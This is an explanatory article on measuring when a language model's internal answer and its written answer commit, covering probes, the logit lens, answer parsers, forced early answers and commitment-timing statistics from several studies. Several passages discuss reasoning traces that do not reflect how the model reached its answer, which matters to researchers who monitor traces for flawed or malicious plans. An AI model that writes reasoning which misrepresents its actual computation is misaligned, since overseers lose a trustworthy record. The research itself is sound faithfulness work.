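# Output commitment and representational commitment: measuring when a language model's internal state and its emitted answer agree

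## How a language model produces an answer, and what can be read along the way

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time. Many current models answer a question by first writing out some reasoning, called the trace or chain of thought, and then giving a final answer. At some point the answer stops changing, and researchers identify that point in two ways. Output commitment is the point at which the text first gives an identifiable answer that the model does not later change. Representational commitment is the point from which an observer can read the model's eventual answer in the network's internal activity and can continue to do so until the end.

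Output commitment and representational commitment can happen at different times. A model can hold a stable answer internally while its text still looks undecided, and it can write an answer before its internal state has stabilized. This gap matters to anyone who treats the reasoning trace as a record of how the model reached its answer, as safety researchers do when they monitor traces for flawed logic or malicious plans. Most measurements of the gap date from 2026. Many appear in preprints, and they concern open-weight models, whose internals outsiders can inspect. Understanding these measurements requires knowing how a model gets from a text to its next word.

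### From the text so far to a set of scores

The network takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Models split text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens*, a paper about a browser tool for looking inside language models (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). The network converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a series of layers, each of which adds something to it. There are usually 12 to 96 layers, with more in some recent models, according to the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025).

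A hidden state, sometimes called an activation, is the vector at one layer and one token position. A text of 500 tokens in a model with 40 layers produces 20,000 hidden states. In the lower layers, a hidden state mostly represents the token at its own position. Jurafsky and Martin explain that in the highest layers it usually represents the next token, because training pushes those layers towards prediction.

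Information moves between positions through attention, which computes a weighted sum of the vectors at the current and earlier positions and adds the result to the current vector. Later positions are never included, so the hidden states at token 200 are the same whether the text stops there or continues for another thousand tokens. This makes it possible to date when a model commits to an answer, because a researcher can let the model finish and then examine the hidden states at token 200 exactly as they were before the later tokens existed.

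At the top of the stack the model multiplies the last layer's vector by a matrix, the unembedding, and gets one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. In a later draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work this through for the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

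### From scores to one token

A rule picks each token from the model's probability distribution. Greedy selection always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities.

Suppose a model is about to write its answer. "Yes" has a logit of 2.0, "no" has a logit of 1.8, and every other token has negligible probability. The probability of "yes" then depends only on the difference of 0.2. It is $1/(1+e^{-0.2})$, or about 0.55, and the probability of "no" is about 0.45. In a hundred runs from this point, greedy selection would give "yes" every time, while sampling would give "no" about 45 times.

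If the difference is 5 instead of 0.2, "yes" has a probability above 0.99, and the two rules almost always produce the same word. The greedy output is "yes" in both cases, so a reader can't tell from the text alone whether "yes" was nearly certain or only slightly more likely.

Most systems sample, because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. They usually adjust the odds with a setting called temperature, and the model divides every logit by it before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the logit difference of 0.2 becomes 0.4, and the probability of "yes" rises to 0.60. At 0.1, the difference becomes 2, and the probability rises to 0.88. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy selection. A statement like "the model answers yes 60% of the time" therefore describes the model at a chosen temperature.

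The model then adds the selected token to the text and the cycle starts again. *N-GRPO* (2026), a paper on a training method that relies on sampling, describes how the model looks up the sampled token's vector and feeds it in as the next input. That vector depends only on which token was sampled, so a "no" sampled with a probability of 0.45 enters as the same vector as a "no" sampled with a probability of 0.99, although later positions can still use earlier hidden states through attention.

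### The text fixes the hidden states, and chance comes afterwards

Much of the later argument about commitment depends on the order of events inside this loop. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes it as a causal chain: token history, model state, token scores, token selection, next token. With fixed weights, the text so far determines every hidden state and logit. Randomness enters only when a token is selected, after the hidden states for that position have been computed.

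Two of the hundred sampled runs above, one that wrote "yes" and one that wrote "no", had the same text up to that word. They therefore had the same hidden states and the same probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, so no reading of those states could have distinguished the runs. Their hidden states differ from the next position on because their texts differ. In a related warning for research on deception, Shkolnikov notes that a model whose scores clearly favour a true statement will still occasionally sample a false one, and that the output alone does not reveal which of the two the scores favoured.

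The model samples every token in a long trace, so two runs on the same question usually diverge within a few sentences. By the tenth paragraph, their texts and hidden states are different. A hidden state therefore depends on the text generated so far, not only on the question.

Greedy selection avoids this branching, but continuing a partial trace greedily can't show whether the answer was already settled. If a researcher cuts a greedy trace in half and lets the model continue greedily from the cut, it reproduces the second half word for word and reaches the same answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, call this test tautological because the procedure is deterministic and would give the same answer whatever the state at the cut had been like. They generate most of their traces greedily, for reproducibility, so they need a measure that uses the probabilities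 instead of only rerunning the text.

The same prompt can receive slightly different logits on two occasions, even under greedy selection, because computers round intermediate results and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), following He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab, explains that a server processes one user's request in a batch with other people's, and the size of the batch can change that order. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) adds that providers often route successive requests to different processors. These differences barely change a split of 0.55 to 0.45, but they can flip a greedy choice when two tokens are almost exactly tied, and one flipped token changes everything after it. For commitment research, this is mostly a reason to compute hidden states on a fixed text under controlled conditions, and it doesn't change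 the causal order.

### Traces, steps, probes and the logit lens

To follow an answer along a trace, researchers must divide the trace into steps, and the size of a step varies from study to study. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) take the text between the markers that open and close the model's reasoning and split it at blank lines, so each step is a paragraph. Zhang and colleagues work token by token, so a delay of five steps is five tokens in their paper but five paragraphs in *Reasoning Theater*.

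The next-token probabilities are available at every position, but they are usually not enough to show which answer the model will give. Halfway through a sentence such as "First add the two larger", they describe how the sentence might continue, and "yes" and "no" have almost no probability. If the answer is already present inside the network at that point, finding it requires other methods.

One such means is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from hidden states, here the model's eventual answer. They run the model on many questions, save the hidden states along each trace, label them with that run's final answer, and fit the classifier to the data from some of the questions. Its accuracy on the remaining questions indicates how much information about the eventual answer the hidden states carry at each point. The Bau Lab, an interpretability research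 group, points out in its teaching material that a probe needs a set of labels defined beforehand. A probe that sorts hidden states into A, B, C and D therefore can't be used to detect that the model is heading for something else. Zhang and colleagues also object that a probe can reveal accessible information without establishing what the model currently prefers or what drives its computation.

The logit lens needs no training or labels. It takes a hidden state from an intermediate layer and applies the unembedding, which the model normally applies only after the final layer. This produces a ranking of possible next tokens, as if the remaining layers were missing. Lincroft and colleagues describe a workshop in which philosophy graduate students tried this on Llama-3.1-8B. One participant, curious about gender stereotypes, entered a list of pairs (man and woman, king and queen, actor and actress)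 that ended with "pilot" and a blank. "Steward" ranked high before the final layer, where the top token was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

The episode also illustrates that a token ranked first in a middle layer may lose that rank in a later layer, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a high-ranking token. Lincroft and colleagues' lens shows what is present in a hidden state, but not what the model will write. Long traces are harder still to read this way, because the lens expresses everything as candidates for the next token, and the next token in the middle of a trace is seldom the answer.

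### Four answers to one question

These tools can give four different "answers" for one model and one question at the same moment. The easiest mistake in studying commitment is to measure one of these answers and draw conclusions about another.

| Answer | How researchers obtain it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | From the answer key of the test | The question alone |
| Eventual answer | From the end of the finished run | The question and every token selected on the way |
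| Answer if stopped now | By cutting the trace at some point and making the model answer at once | The text up to the cut and the wording of the request |
| Answer readable from the hidden states | By applying a probe or a similar method at some point | The text up to that point, the layer, and the method |

The correct answer and the model's eventual answer differ only when the model is wrong, so the distinction is easy to miss on easy questions. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a comparison of two sums, Qwen3-4B-Instruct answered 84.4% of 64 problems correctly. On the rest, a probe that tracks the correct answer and a probe that tracks what the model is about to write should give opposite answers. Only the second kind of probe is relevant to commitment, because a model can be firmly committed to a wrong answer.

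The eventual answer is also a property of the whole run, because under sampling the same first half of a trace may lead to "yes" in one continuation and "no" in another. If the model would answer "yes" when stopped halfway but the run ends in "no", neither observation is wrong.

The difference between stopping the model and reading its hidden states is subtler. To stop the model, the researcher must add text, even if it is only a short request for the final answer. That request changes the token history and so, by Shkolnikov's chain, produces new hidden states. Boppana and colleagues note that the model also gets a few extra passes of computation before it answers, and can use them to combine information from all layers of the earlier text. It may therefore work out an answer in response to the request. A probe reads the existing hidden states without giving the model any extra computation,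 but it may pick up information that the model would not have acted on.

Boppana and colleagues took all these readings on multiple-choice questions with four options. At successive points in a trace, they applied a probe, forced an answer, and gave the text so far to a second language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had to name the option the text had committed to or reply that it could not tell. They compared all three results with the model's final answer rather than with the correct one. The second model stands in for a careful human reader, so its response is a measure of output commitment.

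Researchers who make such comparisons ask two main questions. The first is when the model's eventual answer, the answer it gives if stopped early, and the answer in its hidden states agree, and from what point they keep agreeing. The second is whether the stable internal answer or the written answer comes first. Researchers measure this order as a lead, which is the number of tokens or steps by which internal commitment precedes output commitment. The lead is negative when the written answer comes first.

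## Output commitment: when an answer counts as given

A lead is the distance between the point where a model commits to an answer internally and the point where it gives that answer in writing. Researchers locate the second point in at least four ways, even though anyone can read the text, and on a long trace the results can be thousands of tokens apart.

Take an invented question. A box holds three rows of four eggs. Ann buys two boxes and uses 12 eggs. How many are left: 6, 12, 18 or 24? A model writes eight sentences:

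1. The options are 6, 12, 18 and 24.
2. One box holds 3 × 4 = 12 eggs.
3. Maybe the answer is 12.
4. Two boxes hold 24 eggs, and 24 − 12 = 12, so the answer is 12.
5. Wait, she used older eggs, so the answer is 24.
6. No, she used eggs from the new boxes, so the answer is 12.
7. Checking again, 12 + 12 = 24, which fits.
8. Final answer: 12.

### Four dates for one answer

The first mention is the earliest point at which the eventual answer appears in the trace at all, which here is sentence 1.

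The first parseable answer is the earliest point at which a parser, a fixed rule for pulling an answer out of text, returns one. Zhang and colleagues call this the answer onset and define it as

$$\tau_{\text{onset}} = \min\{t : \pi(r_{1:t}) \text{ is defined}\}$$

where $r_{1:t}$ is the first $t$ tokens of the response and $\pi$ is the parser. The date depends heavily on $\pi$. A parser that accepts any number after "the answer is" returns 12 at sentence 3, while one that requires a line beginning "Final answer:" returns nothing until sentence 8.

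To find the last change, a researcher lists every candidate answer in order and looks for the start of the unbroken run that reaches the end. If the candidates $a_1, \dots, a_n$ stand at positions $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and $a^*$ is the eventual answer, the date is $t_k$, with

$$k = \min\{j : a_i = a^* \text{ for all } i \ge j\}$$

In the egg trace this is sentence 6.

The explicit declaration that the answer is final comes at sentence 8, and ordinary benchmark scoring relies on this declaration. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) describes the standard approach as taking the single answer at the end of the response, usually from inside a formatted box. Some traces end before declaring a final answer. In *APR*, a paper on shortening traces, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked at runs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B that hit a limit of 8,192 tokens while still reasoning. Depending on the benchmark,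 between 9% and 41% of these runs already contained the correct answer, but a rule that requires a declaration identifies no point at which they gave it.

Only the last change fully accounts for withdrawal. Sentence 5 doesn't affect the first mention or the first parseable answer, because both are fixed once the text reaches them. A declaration normally comes after any withdrawals, but a model can withdraw a declaration too, and the researcher then has to use the last declaration. Output commitment therefore corresponds to the last change, but this can only be identified in hindsight, since a reader at sentence 4 can't know that sentence 5 is coming.

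All four dates also rest on the assumption that a model writes its text in the order it appears on the page. Diffusion language models can finalize an answer before the reasoning that appears above it.

### Hard cases

The table takes the difficulties one at a time, as if each were the only one in its trace.

| Hard case | First mention | First parseable answer | Last change | Declaration as final |
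|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restated options include the answer | Too early | No effect if the parser needs an answer phrase | No effect if the extractor skips lists | No effect |
| An intermediate value equals the answer | Too early | No effect if the parser needs an answer phrase | Too early if the extractor takes it for an answer | No effect |
| Hedged guess ("maybe 12") | Too early | Too early with a loose parser | Depends on whether hedges count | No effect |
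| Answer given, withdrawn, given again | Too early | Too early | Falls on the return to the answer | Falls after the return |
| Final line contradicts the trace | Too early if the final answer came up before | May date the abandoned answer | Falls on the final line | Falls on the final line |

Researchers disagree most about hedges. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, told their human checkers that "So the answer is 5?" is a valid candidate. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, exclude questions and bare guesses. They count a sentence only if it contains an answer value and the model could plausibly stop reasoning within the next couple of sentences. They make an exception at the end of a trace, where they count a remark that the right answer may not be listed but option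 A is closest, because the model did stop there. The same wording in the middle of a trace might not qualify.

The two groups also treat calculations differently. Kang and colleagues accept any line that settles the question after one trivial step, so "24 − 12 = 12" would count even without the words "so the answer is". Cheng and colleagues reject a sentence made up only of numbers and symbols. On many traces, this difference alone would lead Kang and colleagues to count the answer as given earlier.

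When the final line contradicts the trace, the last change of answer is easy to date but hard to interpret. If sentence 8 read "Final answer: 24", the eventual answer would be 24 and output commitment would fall on the last line, although the text had just argued for 12. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) calls this a reasoning reversal and separates it from cases where the answer ignores points the reasoning raised. *CORA* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, groups contradictory answers with answers that the reasoning does not support with substantive evidence, so its inconsistency rate does not measure reversals alone. *AutoRubric* (2025) reports that a language model used as a judge can find such mismatches with over 85% recall and over 90% precision, based on a manual check of 100 predictions. Studies of commitment would do better to report these runs separately,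 because an average lead would not distinguish them from ordinary late answers.

### The instruments and their errors

A fixed-format parser works well as long as the model follows the format. Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct to fill in five lines, ending with the verdict, and their parser succeeded on all 352 traces of the main experiment. With one of the prompts, Qwen2.5-3B and GLM-4-9B copied the line label and wrote "line5: Final answer = yes", which the strict parser rejected and a relaxed one accepted. When Zhang and colleagues let the model write more freely, the parser failed more often. The results then cover only the traces it could parse, which may differ from the rest.

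A parser can also be late when it works perfectly. The question in Zhang and colleagues' main task is whether the sum of four numbers is even. The template's third line gives the total, the fourth says "even" or "odd", and the fifth gives the verdict. A human reader knows the answer by the fourth line, but the parser doesn't detect one until the "yes" or "no" on the fifth. The delay is only a few tokens after "even", but it lengthens any lead that researchers measure against the onset the parser records.

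String matching over the cumulative text tends to err in the other direction. It checks whether the answer has appeared anywhere so far, so it counts restated options and intermediate values as answers, and it can't detect when the model later withdraws an answer. Belief-CoT Agreement, which compares a model's internal state with its text, uses string matching to label the text. Option letters can also match ordinary words. On a test with options A to J, the "A" in "A benzene ring" and the "I" in "I think" are both valid options. Cheng and colleagues skip these two letters when a lowercase word follows, unless a cue such as "option" comes first.

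Chang and colleagues add context to the match. They date the answer to the first sentence that contains an expression equivalent to the eventual answer and either includes a concluding word or precedes a sentence that starts a check. If no sentence qualifies, they use the end of the trace. They describe the result as the point where the answer first becomes stable, but the rule selects the first qualifying sentence even if the answer is later withdrawn. In the egg trace, it would select sentence 4 at the latest, before the withdrawal.

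A second language model that monitors the text, like the one Boppana and colleagues used, can use context to dismiss a list of options. Because it judges each portion of text afresh, its reply can also change when the first model changes its answer. The main danger is that the monitor solves the problem itself. After sentence 2, a capable reader could work out 12 without help from the trace. To make this less likely, Boppana and colleagues let the monitor reply "N/A" when the text doesn't yet settle the answer, but a monitor that replies "N/A" too readily will date the answer too late.

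The fourth instrument is a language model that reads the whole trace and lists every candidate answer with its position. It is the most useful instrument for finding when the answer last changed, because that requires the whole sequence. The prompt has to be written for that purpose, though. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) uses an extraction prompt to make the model take the last consistent candidate and ignore contradicted guesses. This accounts for withdrawn answers but returns only the answer, without its position.

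Extractors can pick the wrong sentences or miss the right ones. For mathematics problems, Cheng and colleagues report a precision of 0.91, meaning that human annotators agreed with 91% of the sentences the extractor picked, and a recall of 0.79, meaning that it found 79% of the sentences the annotators had picked. For multiple-choice questions, precision was 0.87 and recall was 0.91. These figures are probably somewhat high because the researchers had used the same annotated traces to refine their prompts. Chang and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to find only the first sentence with the eventual answer, and it picked exactly the right one in 66.4% of 500 test cases. About four fifths of its misses were off by only a little. That is accurate enough for estimating how much of a trace is repetition, but less suitable for measuring a lead of one or two sentences.

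If an extractor misses just the 24 in sentence 5, the record omits the withdrawal, and the last recorded change moves from sentence 6 back to sentence 3 or 4.

### How often the written answer changes

*First Try Matters* is the broadest of these counts. Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 traces from each of eight open-weight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-R1-0528, gpt-oss-20b, Magistral-Small and Qwen3-8B. The problems came from five mathematics benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, Olympiad Bench and Math500. The paper treats each line of text as a step. A separate language model, gpt-oss-120b, extracted the candidate answers, and the paper counts the text between two successive candidates as one reflection.

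People checked 426 extracted candidates from 100 traces and accepted about 94% of them. They judged only what the extractor had found, so the check doesn't measure how many candidates the extractor missed. However, two extractor models, each run with two prompts, produced similar distributions for the position of the first candidate.

Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, meaning a correct answer stayed correct or a wrong answer stayed the same. Corrective reflections, which replace a wrong answer with the right one, usually made up less than 2%. Averaged over the benchmarks, final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first candidates.

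The 2% is a share of reflections, though, and each trace contains several. On Olympiad Bench, Qwen3-8B produced 6.1 candidate answers per trace, or about five reflections. Its first candidate was correct in 72.7% of traces and its final answer in 80.3%. The net gain of 7.6 traces per hundred equals about 1.5% of the reflections, but 28% of the traces that started with a wrong answer. Some of this gain may come from extraction errors, because if the extractor mistook an intermediate value for an answer, the model's actual answer would later look like a correction. Even so, it would be wrong to say that reflection almost never corrects anything on this benchmark.

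Models reflect more on easier problems, where reflection is less necessary. Qwen3-8B gave 6.9 candidate answers per trace on the easier Math500 and 4.3 on AIME 2024. On Math500 it generated an average of 2,522 tokens before the first candidate and 2,345 after it. On AIME 2024 it averaged 10,723 tokens before and 3,676 after.

To test the effect of removing the later text, Kang and colleagues also trained a small detector to end Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first candidate answer. This made responses 29.9% shorter but lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, close to the 81.2% they had measured for first candidates.

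Two other counts, using different definitions, also show that a model's first answer is usually its last. Chang and colleagues found that the two matched in 95.78% of cases for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH500. Cheng and colleagues counted traces in which the model never proposed a second answer, which is a stricter test because an answer can change and change back. These made up 84.4% of traces for Olmo 3 32B Think, 87.6% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 89.3% for Qwen3 32B, on a mix of mathematics and multiple-choice benchmarks. In those traces, the models stated their one answer between 4.7 and 8.6 times on average. Cheng and colleagues excluded traces that reached no final answer within 32,768 tokens, and the models may have changed answers more often in those.

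For these models and tasks, then, the first candidate is usually also the last change, and much of the text after it is repetition. But the model may not have settled on an answer internally by that point, because two different histories could produce the same list of candidates, 12, 12, 12. The hidden states may have settled on 12 long before the first candidate, so that the checks changed nothing. Or another answer may still have had a real chance at the first candidate, like the "yes" with a probability of 0.55, and each successful check may have made 12 more likely.

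Cheng and colleagues have some evidence that repeated statements of an answer don't all come from equivalent states. A word such as "Wait" or "But" follows at least half of the proposals in the middle of a trace, but only about 2% or fewer of the final ones. They also computed a direction from the average difference between hidden states where the model rated its confidence high and those where it rated it low. Adding this direction to the hidden states from a mid-trace proposal onwards led the three models to make 4.2 fewer further proposals on average, while subtracting it led to 4.8 more. Something in the hidden state therefore affects how often a model repeats an answer before it stops. Cheng and colleagues caution that the models may not use this direction to the same extent without intervention.

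## Forced answers: what the model would say if stopped now

A trace that gives the answer 12 three times doesn't show whether the model could still have ended on something else after the first 12. One way to find out is to interrupt the model and make it answer. Researchers call this truncation or early answering, and it has four steps:

1. Let the model finish its trace, and save the text.
2. Cut the text after step $i$.
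3. Add the marker that closes the reasoning block, and then the opening words of an answer.
4. Read the probabilities of the possible answers at the next position, or let the model write its answer out.

Repeating this at every step produces a series of forced answers $A_0, A_1, \dots, A_n$, from no reasoning at all to the complete trace. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, write the text they feed to the model as

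$$X_i = P + \text{open} + C_i + \text{close} + S$$

where $P$ is the question, $C_i$ is the first $i$ sentences of the trace, and "open" and "close" are the markers around the reasoning. $S$ is the answer prompt. For mathematics and multiple-choice questions it reads "Therefore, the final answer is" and then opens a box for the answer.

Several current studies build on *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, in which Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied how much reasoning is post-hoc, meaning that the model produces it after the conclusion is already certain. They gave a 175-billion-parameter chat model eight multiple-choice tests and sampled 100 reasoning traces per question. They cut each trace after every sentence, forced an answer at each cut, and counted how often it matched the answer after the complete trace. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the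 time on three school-science tests, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems.

Reasoning could also change answers without improving them. On LogiQA, a logic test, it raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet AQuA was the only test where answers depended more on the later sentences of the reasoning.

Those traces averaged four sentences, so there was little to gain from finding where in them the model committed to an answer. Current reasoning models write hundreds or thousands of tokens, and recent papers use the series of forced answers to look for a turning point in each trace.

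### Between the text and the hidden states

A forced answer measures what the model would answer if pushed at that point, not what it was about to write. It is also only an indirect measure of the hidden states because, as Boppana and colleagues point out, the model can do extra computation while processing the prompt that forces the answer. In the egg problem, the text through sentence 2 establishes only that one box holds 12 eggs. If the model then gives a forced answer of 12, it may already have had the result, or it may have worked out 24 − 12 while processing the words "the final answer is".

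Two experiments suggest that extra passes do little by themselves. Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest trace, and found no gain in accuracy. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026) used random tokens instead, on three Qwen3 and two gpt-oss models. The random tokens changed accuracy by −3.9 to +4.2 percentage points, while real traces of the same length raised it by 18.1 to 33.1 points. Neither experiment is conclusive, because dots and random tokens give a model nothing to work on, while an answer prompt normally follows real reasoning that may be one step from the result.

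The wording of the prompt can also distort the answer. Ballon and colleagues asked for a single letter, but Qwen3-8B put its answer in a formatted box in 27% of traces. This biased its forced answers towards "A", and measured accuracy fell between the 90% point and the end of the trace. Without checking the format, a researcher might have concluded that the model was changing correct answers to wrong ones near the end of the trace.

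Even an undistorted forced answer doesn't show what answer the model would have reached if it had kept reasoning. A researcher can measure that by cutting the trace and sampling many free continuations from that point. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) defines the stability of a partial trace as the share of $N$ sampled continuations that reach the original trace's final answer. If a model answers 12 when stopped but only 60 of 100 continuations end in 12, further reasoning could still change the answer.

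Ballon and colleagues compared stopping with continuing on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They took traces from which one model had given a wrong forced answer and passed the first fifth of each to a second, usually stronger model. Depending on the pair of models, the second was right 20.8% to 34.1% of the time when it had to answer at once, and 42.9% to 68.1% when it could finish reasoning first. The same partial text can therefore support quite different answers under the two tests. Because the second model was reading another model's trace, these figures don't measure how often a model abandons its own forced answer.

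The continuations must be sampled, because a greedy continuation of a greedy trace only repeats the rest of that trace. A forced answer avoids this problem because the added prompt makes the model's input differ from the recorded trace.

### A score at every token

Zhang and colleagues apply the idea at every token and replace the forced answer with an exact score. They use three versions of the even-sum task and one task that compares two sums. In all four, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's five-line template ends with a yes-or-no verdict.

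For a possible wording $y$ of the answer, with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the score at state $\xi$ is its log-probability as a continuation of the text so far:

$$S(y \mid \xi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid \xi, y_{<t})$$

An answer can have several accepted wordings, so Zhang and colleagues add up their probabilities and take the logarithm of the total. If $\Sigma(a)$ is the set of wordings for answer $a$, then

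$$S(a \mid \xi) = \log \sum_{y \in \Sigma(a)} e^{S(y \mid \xi)}, \qquad \delta(\xi) = S(\text{yes} \mid \xi) - S(\text{no} \mid \xi)$$

Suppose the model gives "Verdict: yes" a probability of 0.06, "Verdict: Yes" 0.02 and "Verdict: no" 0.01. The two forms of "yes" add up to 0.08, so $\delta = \ln(0.08/0.01) \approx 2.08$, and "yes" has 89% of the two answers' combined probability. A negative $\delta$ would mean that "no" was more probable.

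$\delta$, which Zhang and colleagues present as an exact property of the model's state, is closely related to a forced answer. The probability of "Verdict: yes" is the probability of the label "Verdict:" times the probability of "yes" after that label. If each answer has one wording, the label contributes equally to both scores and cancels in the subtraction, leaving the log-odds of yes against no after "Verdict:" has been attached to the unfinished text. The wording can therefore change the result. In one version of the task, scoring plain "yes" and "no" without the label changed which answer scored higher at 11% of the positions tested.

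The commitment time is the first token at which $\delta$ favours the eventual answer $a^*$ by at least a threshold $\gamma$, provided that the favoured answer $a_s$ does not change again before the answer onset:

$$\tau_{\text{commit}} = \min\{t < \tau_{\text{onset}} : a_t = a^*,\ |\delta_t| \ge \gamma,\ a_s = a^* \text{ for all } t \le s < \tau_{\text{onset}}\}$$

The lead is $\tau_{\text{onset}} - \tau_{\text{commit}}$. The main experiments use $\gamma = 2$, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.88. The margin has to reach this level only once and can shrink afterwards, as long as the other answer never becomes more likely.

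| Task version | Traces | Mean onset (token) | Mean lead (tokens) | Mean lead in the stricter run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even sum, original prompt | 96 | 43.1 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Even sum, reworded prompt | 96 | 53.8 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Even sum, "affirmative" or "negative" | 96 | 41.3 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Comparison of two sums | 64 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

Raising the threshold to 8 shortens the main leads, but they remain between about 14 and 21 tokens. Formatting has a much larger effect. In the stricter run, which required parser-compatible output before any scoring, the leads on the even-sum task fell to about four tokens. If the stricter template, like the main one, asks for "even" or "odd" on the line above the verdict, the whole four-token lead can come after the word that reveals the answer.

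Every mean lead is positive by definition, so the sign is uninformative. The method searches only before the onset, which makes the smallest possible lead one token. A trace without a qualifying token counts as uncommitted and is left out of the average, so the method can't return a negative lead even if the answer was written before it was stable. For the same reason, the confidence intervals that Zhang and colleagues report had to lie above zero.

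The size of the lead is more informative, though it needs a baseline. In the original even-sum task, the median lead was 10 tokens, and $\delta$ changed sign 4.3 times per trace on average. If those changes fell at random points across 43 tokens, the last stretch without a change would average at least eight tokens.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a simple rule that stops at the first token where $\delta$ has a margin of at least 2 and the latest signs, up to three, agree. On the even-sum tasks, $\delta$ often strongly favoured one answer before the model had written any arithmetic, so the rule stopped almost immediately. It matched the eventual answer only 51% to 52% of the time, no better than chance. The definition therefore depends mainly on the requirement that the sign never changes again, which a researcher can check only afterwards. Rules tuned on some of the traces from the stricter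 run matched the eventual answer on 89.5% to 100% of the rest, but on the even-sum tasks they waited until the model was at least 65% of the way to its answer.

The result is strongest for the comparison of two sums, where the simple rule matched the eventual answer 95% of the time and the lead covered most of the trace. In eight of the ten problems the model got wrong, $\delta$ had settled on the wrong answer before the verdict, with a mean lead of 18.6 tokens.

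Zhang and colleagues also looked for $\delta$ in the hidden states. A linear readout from layer 21, trained and tested on the same version of the even-sum task, predicted $\delta$ with a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96. When they left the reworded version out of training, the correlation on that version fell to 0.44. A readout trained on all three versions recovered $\delta$ well, so the information was still there, but a direction found with one prompt did not carry over to another.

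The pilot experiment then used steering, which means adding a vector to a hidden state to see whether the output changes. At layer 24 and the strongest setting, 68% of the states moved in the intended direction, but the average shift in $\delta$ was only 0.115, against an average margin of 2.58. The favoured answer changed in 1.6% of states, and no written verdict changed. Either the direction has little influence on the answer or the steering was too weak. The results are consistent with both explanations, so they don't show that the measured preference determines what the model writes.

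### The largest jump in confidence

Scalena and colleagues work with longer and less uniform traces. They forced an answer after every sentence in traces from gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, on two mathematics benchmarks (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic, and GPQA Diamond. If $p_i$ is the model's confidence in its answer after sentence $i$, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase:

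$$i^* = \arg\max_{1 \le i \le n}\ (p_i - p_{i-1})$$

In gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase in confidence was a median of 4.6 times the second largest across 3,119 traces. Confidence also clustered near its starting and final levels. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning tokens in the Gemma model and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the benchmark. Scalena and colleagues conclude that its position depends mainly on the model family, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasise task difficulty.

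In many traces, the model was fairly confident in other answers before the boundary. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b traces with such intermediate guesses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those without. After the boundary, the forced answer rarely changed, but the model kept rechecking its work, opening sentences with words such as "wait" and "but" about as often as before. Scalena and colleagues call this later reasoning epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

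To test this, they altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME 2025 traces by up to 5 in either direction and forced a new answer. In one condition, they deleted everything after the boundary and altered numbers in the part that remained. In the other, they kept the whole trace and altered numbers only after the boundary. With 20% of the numbers altered, 61% of the answers survived alterations before the boundary and 95% survived alterations after it. With 50% altered, the figures were 27% and 72%.

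The two conditions differ in more than the location of the damage. When Scalena and colleagues altered the later part, the model still had an intact copy of the reasoning that had produced the answer. When they altered the earlier part, they also removed any later sentences that restated the result. Damaging the earlier part while keeping the rest would show how much this removal contributed to the gap. Text after the boundary can still affect the answer, since 28% of answers changed when half of the later numbers were wrong. The original later text may not change the answer simply because it agrees with it.

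### What the selection of traces guarantees

Scalena and colleagues discarded a trace if the model already answered correctly without reasoning, if the reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5, or if a different intermediate answer began with the same token as the final one. For example, 420 and 49 can both start with the token "4". Such collisions affected about 9% of traces overall, but 57% of the Gemma model's traces on AIME 2025.

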